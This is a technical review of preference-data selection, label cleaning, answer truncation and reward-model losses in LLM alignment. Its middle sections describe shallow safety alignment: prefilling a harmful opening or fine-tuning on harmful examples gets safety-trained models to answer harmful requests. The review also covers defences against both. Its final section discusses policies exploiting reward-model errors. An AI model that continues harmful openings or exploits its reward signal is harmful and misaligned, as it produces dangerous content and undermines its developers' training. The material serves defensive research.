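A pair can be correctly labeled and still not be worth training on. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts whose answers differ clearly in quality. For each prompt, they sample five answers and use a reward model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that one answer beats another. The preference variance is the average of $(\hat p - \tfrac12)^2$ over all pairs of answers. It ranges from 0 to 0.25 and is close to zero for "Are you an AI assistant?", where the answers barely differ.

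Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, so the model can't learn much from a prompt with very low variance. High variance doesn't guarantee that a prompt is useful, because the result is only an upper bound and a large update can also be a bad one.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In a separate test, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts beat training on the full dataset, 34.3% to 32.5%. The paper describes the labels in that test as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

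Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure how useful each preference pair is for a particular model. They start from an influence score, which estimates whether a training step on one pair would also reduce the loss on a separate validation set. The middle third of pairs by score worked best. The lowest-scoring pairs made the model worse on held-out data, and the highest-scoring pairs led it to overfit.

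Influence scores need a gradient for every pair, which took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a one-billion-parameter model. The team's faster substitute, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. It calculates how much each pair's loss falls when the model trains on the validation set, as well as the pair's current DPO margin, and keeps the pairs in the middle range on both.

Training on 64% of the pairs, selected in this way, raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against its SFT version on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 87.1%. Qwen3 8B improved from 63.9% to 71.5%. A random 64% gave Llama only 75.9%, so the gain doesn't come from using less data. But Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labelled pairs for validation and never used them in the "full data" runs, so the selected subset benefited indirectly from labels that those runs lacked.

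### Is data quality a property of the data?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs they selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. The evidence for harm is weak, because that benchmark has only 80 questions and the same selection left Qwen's result on AlpacaEval unchanged. Training only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM discarded still produced models that beat their SFT versions on AlpacaEval. The evidence that a pair's usefulness varies between models is stronger, and it agrees with Gao, Li and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn from harder pairs.

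Developers can correct preference labels once and share the result, because whether a label matches what people prefer doesn't depend on the model. But how useful a pair is for training depends on what the model already knows, which changes as it trains. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between a pair's margin and its influence score fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 after five passes through the data. Cleaning a published dataset therefore can't make it the most useful one for every model.

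Yeh and Li estimate that cleaning all of Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o costs about $350. The committee needs up to six hours on four H200 processors, while SFT and DPO together take at most three and a half. A developer only has to do either kind of cleaning once per dataset, whereas LossDiff-IRM requires a short training run, a second run on the validation set and a new round of scoring for each model. Noise-tolerant losses add little computation to a training run, but the developer needs another run for every error rate they try.

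A small reward model may be enough for some methods. Guo and colleagues' selection method worked about as well with a reward model of one billion parameters as with one of eight billion.

### What a judge may remove

Suppose that 70% of people prefer a direct answer and 30% prefer a gentler one, and that each pair has a label from one person. A judge that always picks the majority's answer will flag every label from the minority. Removing or flipping those labels leaves only labels that favor direct answers, so the DPO loss is no longer minimized at a finite margin.

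Robust DPO can do the same. If the developer treats the 30% disagreement as a 30% error rate, the loss corrects the 70% preference to 100%. Conservative DPO with the same setting learns 58%, which understates the majority. Plain DPO on the original labels would learn the true figure of 70%.

A judge's bias can do more damage. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 100 pairs, and annotators chose it in 70. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will flag those 70 correct labels. Removing them leaves 30 pairs, all of which teach the model to prefer the worse answer. If the same judge then evaluates the model, its scores will show an improvement.

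Yeh and Li used GPT-4o with the same prompt to clean data and to compare the finished models, but this doesn't seem to have favoured the data GPT-4o cleaned. On Anthropic-HH, GPT-4o judged the model trained on GPT-4o's filtered data at least as good as the uncleaned baseline in 49% of cases, compared with 71% for the model trained on the committee's data. However, a committee offers less protection if its members share a bias, and many reward models learn from similar data.

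Yeh and Li acknowledge that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but their benchmark does not measure this. They compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 examples and found high agreement, but agreement with typical annotators can't show how cleaning affects people with minority views. A direct test would need several labels for each pair and a record of who gave them. Researchers could then compare how often a cleaning method removes each group's choices, and ask members of each group to rate models trained on the original and cleaned data.

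## Why can training on only the start of each answer work, and what does it miss?

Unlike cleaning, truncation keeps every preference pair and its label, and drops only the later part of both answers. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the answers in four preference datasets to between a quarter and half of their length, then trained Gemma 2B reward models on the shortened answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two complete answers higher. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

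| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

People wrote the answers in SHP, so the pattern is not a quirk of machine-written text.

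The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.45% before training. The rate rose to 24.90% after training on full answers, 25.19% after training on the first half of each answer, and 23.51% after training on the first third. Training on only the first quarter produced no gain, with a win rate of 21.13%.

### Which gains are larger than the noise?

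Each of these figures appears to come from a single training run. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so the choice of test pairs alone gives each accuracy a standard error of nearly one point. The half-point gain on Skywork and the 0.3-point gain with DPO are therefore too small to be evidence of improvement. Small differences also depend on how the benchmark weights its four sections. If the sections were weighted equally, the Skywork model trained on 40% of each answer would score 0.8 points below the full-answer model instead of 0.5 above it.

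The six-point gain on RLHFlow is too large to be sampling error in the test, but it comes almost entirely from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Chat and safety scores fell slightly. Skywork shows a similar pattern at 40%, with reasoning up by 11 points and chat down by 10. On UltraFeedback and SHP, halving the answers slightly lowered the reasoning score.

The second half of a maths solution usually contains the result, so removing it should not help a reward model recognise correct solutions. More likely, the model learned a misleading cue from the full answers in RLHFlow, and truncation weakened that cue. Repeated runs would show whether the gain is stable. The losses of 3 to 10 points at 25% are better established, since they appear on all four datasets.

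### Why the beginning carries so much

One explanation is that the start of an answer largely determines the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token and found that their predictions differed most at the start. They then used the DPO model to generate the first tokens of each answer and the reference model to generate the rest. This achieved higher reward than blending the two models throughout, at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

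Training also acts most strongly on early tokens. In SFT, the push on a token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 10% gets a push of 0.9, and one at 95% gets 0.05. The words after "I cannot help with" are easy to predict, so the model learns little from them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for SFT and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Their theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but they measured probabilities closer to 0.5, so real models follow this tendency only loosely.

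This evidence shows where in an answer training changes a model. Those changes can be largest at the start even if the difference in quality lies later, so the evidence doesn't show that people judge answers by their openings.

Another explanation is that later text mostly adds noise. Instead of truncating answers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave later tokens less weight in the objective in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, multiplying the term for token $t$ in the DPO margin by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, which worked best, token 100 counts for 13% of its normal weight and token 200 for 2%.

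On pairs that Gemma 2 9B had written itself, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 53.4% with DPO to 59.7%. Discarding later tokens entirely raised it to only 54.7%, and weighting them more heavily than early ones did worse than DPO. Later tokens seem less informative than early ones but still useful, since discarding them lost most of the gain.

Part of the gain may come from the decaying weights acting much like a lower $\beta$. Shao and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for both methods, but the weights add up to at most the equivalent of 50 full-weight tokens, which shrinks the margin.

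Decay also reduces the effect of answer length more than truncation does. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut each answer by a percentage of its length. If that cut is half, a chosen answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200 become 200 and 100. The chosen answer is still twice as long, so a model can still learn to prefer longer answers. Under decay, the same two answers have total weights of 50.0 and 49.1. Cutting every answer after the same number of tokens would show how much of the truncation result depends on length.

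Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks reward surface features that appear early in an answer, such as tone and layout. Human ratings suggest that this doesn't fully explain Shao and colleagues' gains. Four people compared answers to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and preferred the decay-trained model's answer in 116 cases and the DPO model's in 48. No such ratings exist for the truncated models. Qi, Qiu and colleagues themselves call training on truncated data "shallow alignment", which improves scores but may move models further from human values.

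Position may not be the best guide to which text is useful. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removed the most common tokens from answers in Anthropic-HH and scored what remained. These scores agreed with the human labels in 61.4% of pairs, and the remaining text carried more preference signal than the common tokens did. A rare word, such as the name of a drug, can matter wherever it occurs. If two answers about medication differ only in a dose in the last paragraph, truncation makes them identical, and the model can't learn anything from their label.

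### Safety training that stops after a few words

On Skywork, cutting each training answer to its first half lowered the RewardBench safety score only from 82.2% to 80.7%. This is unsurprising because a refusal is usually recognisable from its first words. For the same reason, the benchmark can't detect whether a model would stay safe later in an answer.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that models often continue an answer the way it began. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any safety training, and it answered 69% of them harmfully. When they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2%. The chat version, which has had safety training, refused when it wrote its own opening. But when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in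 42% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57%.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening token. The probability of continuing after that token need not change. Ordinary data does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't start them with harmful instructions, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning never samples the bad opening that would be penalized. This is another case of the coverage problem, where the loss doesn't measure how the model treats answers that are missing from the data.

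The team's data fix adds the missing cases through safety recovery examples, which contain a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The model trains only on the refusal. The team built these examples from 256 requests. Half of the time they left out the harmful opening, and otherwise they used up to 100 tokens of it. They also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, which works like a KL penalty on those requests.

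After this training, five harmful opening tokens led to a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, down from 42%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model also resisted other attacks better. Adversarial text added to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Any extra safety training might have produced some of this improvement. Lyu and colleagues ran a control that rules this out as the main cause. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on plain refusals, on recovery examples that start with harmful text, or on refusals with harmful text somewhere within them. The table shows how often the models answered harmfully when the answer already contained 50 tokens of harmful text.

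| Training examples | Harmful text at the start (%) | Harmful text within a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery from any point | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Adding more refusals didn't help, while recovery examples helped most at the positions they covered. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the current model was most likely to continue harmfully. The loss was still the ordinary SFT loss on the refusal, so the improvement came from choosing better examples.

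Changing the objective can also affect later tokens. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for tokens that the pretrained model favours more than the safety-trained model does. They penalise the scores of these tokens in harmful contexts and train the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the safety-trained model. They report 48 to 98% fewer successful attacks on Llama and Qwen models. The tokens they penalise are mostly punctuation and formatting, so it is unclear why the method works so well. Like training on recovery examples, the method requires harmful text, which it uses to compute the penalty.

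### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

Recovery examples help much less when someone fine-tunes the model again. After training on 100 harmful examples, the original Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of harmful requests, and the recovery-trained model still did so for 55.2%. Such fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens most, because the safety-trained model gives harmful openings a very low probability, so the loss on them is high.

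Qi, Panda and colleagues' objective fix limits how far fine-tuning can move each token away from the safety-trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta_t\, d_t\Big), \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token's gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t d_t)$. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was before fine-tuning. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.04 for tokens two to five but 0.90 for later tokens. Fine-tuning can therefore change the body of an answer almost freely but can change its opening only a little.

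The constrained runs also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten steps. Without it, large early steps can damage the opening before the weights shrink. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples.

| Starting model | Standard SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constraint | Constraint with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
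| Recovery-trained model | 55.2 | 51.5 | 9.4 | 5.2 |

Most of the benefit here comes from the constraint, and recovery examples add nothing once the warm-up is in place. The combination did better against one of two other attacks and slightly worse against the other.

When the fine-tuning data were harmless, however, most of the protection came from the ten gentler warm-up steps rather than the constraint. Training on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries, raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate was 3.2% with the constraint and warm-up together, 3.8% with warm-up alone, and 23.1% with the constraint alone. The paper's main comparison used warm-up only in the constrained runs, so it overstates the effect of the new loss on these data.

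Limiting the strong constraint to the opening let the model learn much more from fine-tuning on school maths. With $\beta_t = 2$ at every token, the model gave harmful answers only 0.5% of the time after harmful fine-tuning, but it solved only 2.1% of the maths problems after fine-tuning on maths. It solved 37.4% when the strong constraint covered only the opening, and 41.7% after standard SFT.

### Protecting particular words

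*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by what they are instead of by position. Its method, PACT, compares a safety-trained model with its pretrained version on harmful requests and finds the 50 tokens whose probability rose most on average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, these include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the safety-trained model's and leaves those of other tokens mostly free to change.

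The team fine-tuned models on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on the task and its percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. That percentage was 7.0% before fine-tuning.

| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: harmful | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: harmful | News topics: accuracy | News topics: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
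| Standard SFT | 81.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Constraint on early tokens | 56.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 92.8 | 20.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT was much safer than the older constraint in all three tasks, and on maths it also preserved what the model learned. But Wang and colleagues don't mention tuning the older method for these models or using the warm-up it depends on. On the news task without any harmful examples, standard SFT did almost no damage to safety, yet PACT lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Wang and colleagues tested responses to harmful requests and task accuracy, but not whether keeping the probability of "cannot" high makes the model refuse harmless requests.

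PACT's success comes more from changing the reference that its KL penalty uses than from limiting the penalty to a small set of tokens. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of answers harmful. Restricting it to the 50 tokens brought this to 69.0%, and giving the most important tokens more weight brought it to 51.5%. Changing the reference produced the largest drop, to 10.5%.

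A penalty can preserve only the behaviour that its reference model shows on the text in question. PACT changes the reference because the safety-trained model's own safety training is shallow. Given the harmful answer in a training example, that model also becomes less likely to refuse, so the penalty pulls the new model towards an unsafe target. PACT mixes in the predictions that the safety-trained model makes from the answer so far without the request, which are less affected.

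### Matching the fix to the failure

A model that continues a harmful opening needs training on such openings. Recovery examples are the simplest way to provide that training, and they should cover later positions as well as the start. A constraint that only keeps the model close to its earlier version would preserve the weakness. A model that loses its refusals during someone else's fine-tuning needs a constraint on that fine-tuning, but only the company running it can apply one. If developers release the weights, users can train with any loss they like, so the only protection left is whatever the recovery examples provide.

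There are other ways to deal with shallow safety besides these two fixes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that after reinserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, even deep into an answer, the model's internal state differs clearly between harmful and harmless answers. The model therefore has information that it doesn't use when it simply continues the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early, but it replaces the refusal opening with a written assessment and an explicit decision that governs the rest of the answer.

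How widely these results apply is less certain. The recovery experiments mostly used Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not show that post-training changes only style.

Truncation suits preference data in which the better answer is apparent early, when saving compute matters. Before using it, a developer should test the model on answers that go wrong only near the end, such as a proof with a false last step. The training data must include the endings of such answers, and even then a single label on the whole answer may be too coarse to show where the mistake is.

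## Do better reward models come from better comparisons or from better losses?

The truncation experiments edited the data for reward models and kept the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead trained Gemma 2 27B with eight different losses on the same 80,000 preference pairs and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Loss | How it differs from Bradley-Terry | Accuracy (%) |
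|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | – | 93.8 |
| With temperature | divides the margin by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | gives more weight to pairs with a small or negative margin | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | gives less weight to pairs already in the right order | 93.4 |
| Hinge | stops once the margin reaches a set size | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | changes the shape of the curve | 92.9 |
| Margin MSE | pulls every margin towards a set size | 92.3 |
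| Cross-entropy | judges each answer on its own | 87.6 |

Seven of the eight losses score within 1.5 points of each other. Adding a temperature to the loss doesn't change which rankings it favours, because a reward model can cancel the temperature by multiplying all its scores by the same constant. The versions with and without a temperature still differ by 1.5 points on the Chat section, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

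Cross-entropy is the exception. It came last, and most of its deficit comes from the Chat section, where it scored 74.9% against 95.8% for Bradley-Terry. The paper gives a single learning rate for this model, so better tuning might help some of the alternatives. Cross-entropy has the same pointwise form as ASFT, which also came last among the eight preference losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned.

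The same team also varied the data while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss. An older mixture of 700,000 pairs gave the 27B model a score of 88.1%. A new pool of 378,000 pairs from other public sources gave 92.6%, and 80,000 pairs selected from that pool gave 93.8%. Changing the data raised the score by 5.7 points in total, and most of the gain came from using different sources rather than from filtering them.

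Part of this gain may come from agreeing with GPT-4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the Skywork model with their own on the hardest chat questions. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on questions where people had decided which answer was better, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided. Skywork's training data include pairs that GPT-4 judged.

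### Curating 26 million comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data, collecting 40 million public preference pairs and curating them in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol that let them use search engines, run code and consult other models. The team then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. A group of language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

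The second stage needed no people. The team trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-checked pairs, then used it with the best reward model from the first stage and the language-model judges to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. They kept about 26 million pairs.

The resulting model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for the team's earlier 8B model. An experimental version reached 88.6 by also training on discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

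That 17-point gain came with both better labels and over 300 times as many pairs. An experiment on the first-stage data helps separate their effects. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with discarded pairs flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
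| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with discarded pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data brought large gains only after curation. Collecting more uncurated pairs added only 2.2 points, and a further 12 million brought no improvement over the starting model. With human-guided filtering and flipping, the same eight rounds added 10 points. In another run, a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The rounds don't fully isolate the effect of quantity, because each one targeted the current model's mistakes. Later pairs were therefore probably more useful as well as more numerous.

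Human labels were valuable mainly because the annotators had help. In one test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the differences between the batches of pairs they labelled. Giving annotators notes on what a good answer should contain raised the score to 72.1, and the full protocol, which included outside tools, raised it to 74.2.

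The results also help explain why flipping suspect labels worked here but usually did worse than removal in Yeh and Li's benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues asked people to check a sample of the flips. People agreed with 92% of the flips when the gold model and the best first-stage model chose them together, but with only 57% when the earlier 8B Skywork model chose them, which means nearly half of those flips introduced an error. Without human guidance, flipping lowered the score at seven of the nine points the team measured.

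Much of the improvement may come from training a small model to imitate stronger judges. The language models that labelled the pairs average 86.0 on the same benchmarks when they vote together, almost exactly the 8B model's score. The starting model matters too, since Qwen3 8B reached only 79.3 after training on the same 26 million pairs.

A developer can also keep the data and the loss and change how the model turns an answer into a score. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) adds layers that combine evidence from the last token, the average over all tokens and the tokens that seem most relevant. With 40,500 training pairs, this raised Qwen3 8B from 67.3 to 71.1 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases a reward model's scores. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* version of Qwen3 8B scores 82.6 on that benchmark with an ordinary scoring layer. The training methods differ in other ways, but the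 difference in data seems to matter more than the new layers.

### Losses that need richer labels

The best evidence for changing the objective comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. A regression reward model is trained to predict these ratings by minimising squared error. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later added direct comparisons of the answers, so researchers could also train Bradley-Terry models on the same answers.

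*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares regression with Bradley-Terry on 40 starting models of up to 10 billion parameters. Regression did better on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, by about 13 points on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, regression scored 83.2% and Bradley-Terry 68.7%.

Some of this gap reflects failed training. Falcon3 10B scored 95.5% on the Chat section after regression and 53.1% after Bradley-Terry training. Guessing would score 50%. The paper reports that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and overfitted. It also suggests that the gap shrinks for stronger models, citing Gemma 2 9B, but that model's gap is 15.8 points, above the average.

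The two methods also received different information. For each pair of responses, regression trains on ten ratings, while Bradley-Terry trains on one choice. The regression models trained for two passes through the data instead of one, and Ahrabian and colleagues used preference labels to decide how to combine the five predicted ratings into one score.

Wang and colleagues found a much smaller gap with Llama 3.1 70B. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and plain Bradley-Terry scored 91.5%. They then tried two losses that use the strength of each preference, $m$, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". With $\Delta$ as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the losses are

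$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss requires a wider score gap when the preference is stronger, and the model trained with it scored 91.5%, the same as with the plain loss. The scaled loss gives stronger preferences more weight, and the model trained with it scored 92.7%. When training started from the helpfulness regression model, the score was 93.7% with the scaled loss and 92.7% with the plain loss.

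Both losses use the same labels, so the way a loss uses preference strength seems to matter. But Wang and colleagues point out that the loss that worked amounts to repeating the pairs that have stronger preferences, so it is also a change to the data.

Regression and the scaled loss both need annotation that ordinary preference datasets lack, so neither result shows that a better loss can get more out of a plain list of chosen and rejected answers. Ratings also leave out some information that comparisons contain. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why Wang and colleagues got weaker Bradley-Terry models when they derived preferences from ratings, and why training on ratings first and comparisons second worked best.

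### Length bias as a test case

Length bias is a useful test because researchers have tried to remove it both by changing the comparisons and by changing the loss. In the 700,000-pair mixture that Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used in *RRM*, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could get about 60% of the pairs right just by choosing the answer with more tokens.

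RRM (robust reward model) adds comparisons to the training data by reusing answers from other prompts. For a prompt that asks for a pasta recipe, the new data labels a short recipe as better than a long essay about Rome, and labels two essays about Rome as tied, however much they differ in length. Most of these extra pairs are easy, so the team sampled half of them and kept the ones that an ordinary reward model judged poorly. The final training set had 2.4 million examples.

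The tie label changes the training data rather than the loss function. It is equivalent to including the pair in both orders, each with half weight, like label smoothing at a 50% flip rate, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

RRM's theory leaves open the possibility that a flexible model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but still prefer the longer of two relevant ones. In practice, RRM also relied less on length when comparing relevant answers. In best-of-eight sampling, where a model writes eight answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the average length of the chosen answer fell from 3,072 characters under the ordinary reward model to 1,770 under RRM.

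*ODIN* (2024) changes the reward model's training objective. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and the loss discourages any correlation between the quality score and the answer's length. The policy then trains on the quality score alone. *ODIN* reports a better trade-off between quality and length under two reinforcement learning algorithms.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared the two fixes directly. They had Gemma 2 9B generate five answers to each prompt, used each reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on the resulting pairs with DPO.

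| Reward model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |

Both fixes worked, and ODIN achieved 78% of RRM's improvement in length-controlled win rate. RRM's four-point lead is evidence for the data fix, but the comparison comes from the paper that proposed RRM, and RRM's training set was more than three times the size of the original. The two methods score about the same on MT-Bench. The ties contributed little, so most of RRM's benefit came from pairing relevant answers with irrelevant ones.

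RRM doesn't require anyone to name the bias in advance, an advantage these scores don't measure. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. In best-of-N sampling, RRM picked answers with that phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. ODIN's length output could not have detected this bias. However, RRM's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, although its average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

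Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the data fix further with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Crome adds these pairs to the training data, along with ties between answers to unrelated questions. A Bradley-Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 9B reached 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Crome gained most of its lead in the safety section and did worse than RRM on hard chat questions.

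Crome was also less sensitive than RRM to paraphrasing, odd punctuation and irrelevant text, but these tests don't measure length bias separately. The comparison with RRM is uneven, because Crome gets new quality judgements from Gemini 2.0 Flash, while RRM only rearranges existing answers.

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to repair, so they change the loss. One version of DPO, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe, subtracts a length penalty from the reward. If the penalty is $\alpha$ per token, the derivation of DPO goes through as before and the margin becomes

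$$m = \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0. The pair's initial weight in the update falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the model learns less from it. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The loss treats part of each preference for a longer answer as already explained by length. But $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt, including those that need a long answer.

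SimPO's per-token averaging also addresses length, because a long answer no longer gets a larger score just because its sum has more terms. But in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B chat experiment, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was only 0.9 points above DPO's, and its lack of a reference model, rather than the averaging, may account for that gain. The comparison between RRM and ODIN included neither DPO variant, so it is unknown how they would do against a data fix.

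### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

RewardBench has become a poor guide to progress. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench accuracy rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Papers from 2026 tend to use harder tests, as *AdaJudge* does, or to check benchmark scores against the policies trained with the reward models.

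*Skywork-Reward-V2* ran such a check by using four of its reward models in reinforcement learning, starting from the same SFT models. The last two columns show the policies' average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
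| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the earlier 8B reward model made the Llama policy worse, despite the reward model's 93.1% accuracy on RewardBench. The 4B V2 model has almost the same RewardBench score and produced a policy 6.6 points better. The seven-benchmark average ranks the reward models correctly for both policies. However, four models from one team are a small sample, and the prompts came from the team's own preference data, which may favour the V2 models.

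Accuracy can mislead partly because training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A benchmark measures how many pairs the reward model gets wrong, but a policy can exploit a single consistent mistake, such as a preference for long answers, on every prompt. This would explain why RRM raised average accuracy by 3.5 points but raised the policy's length-controlled win rate by 19 points.

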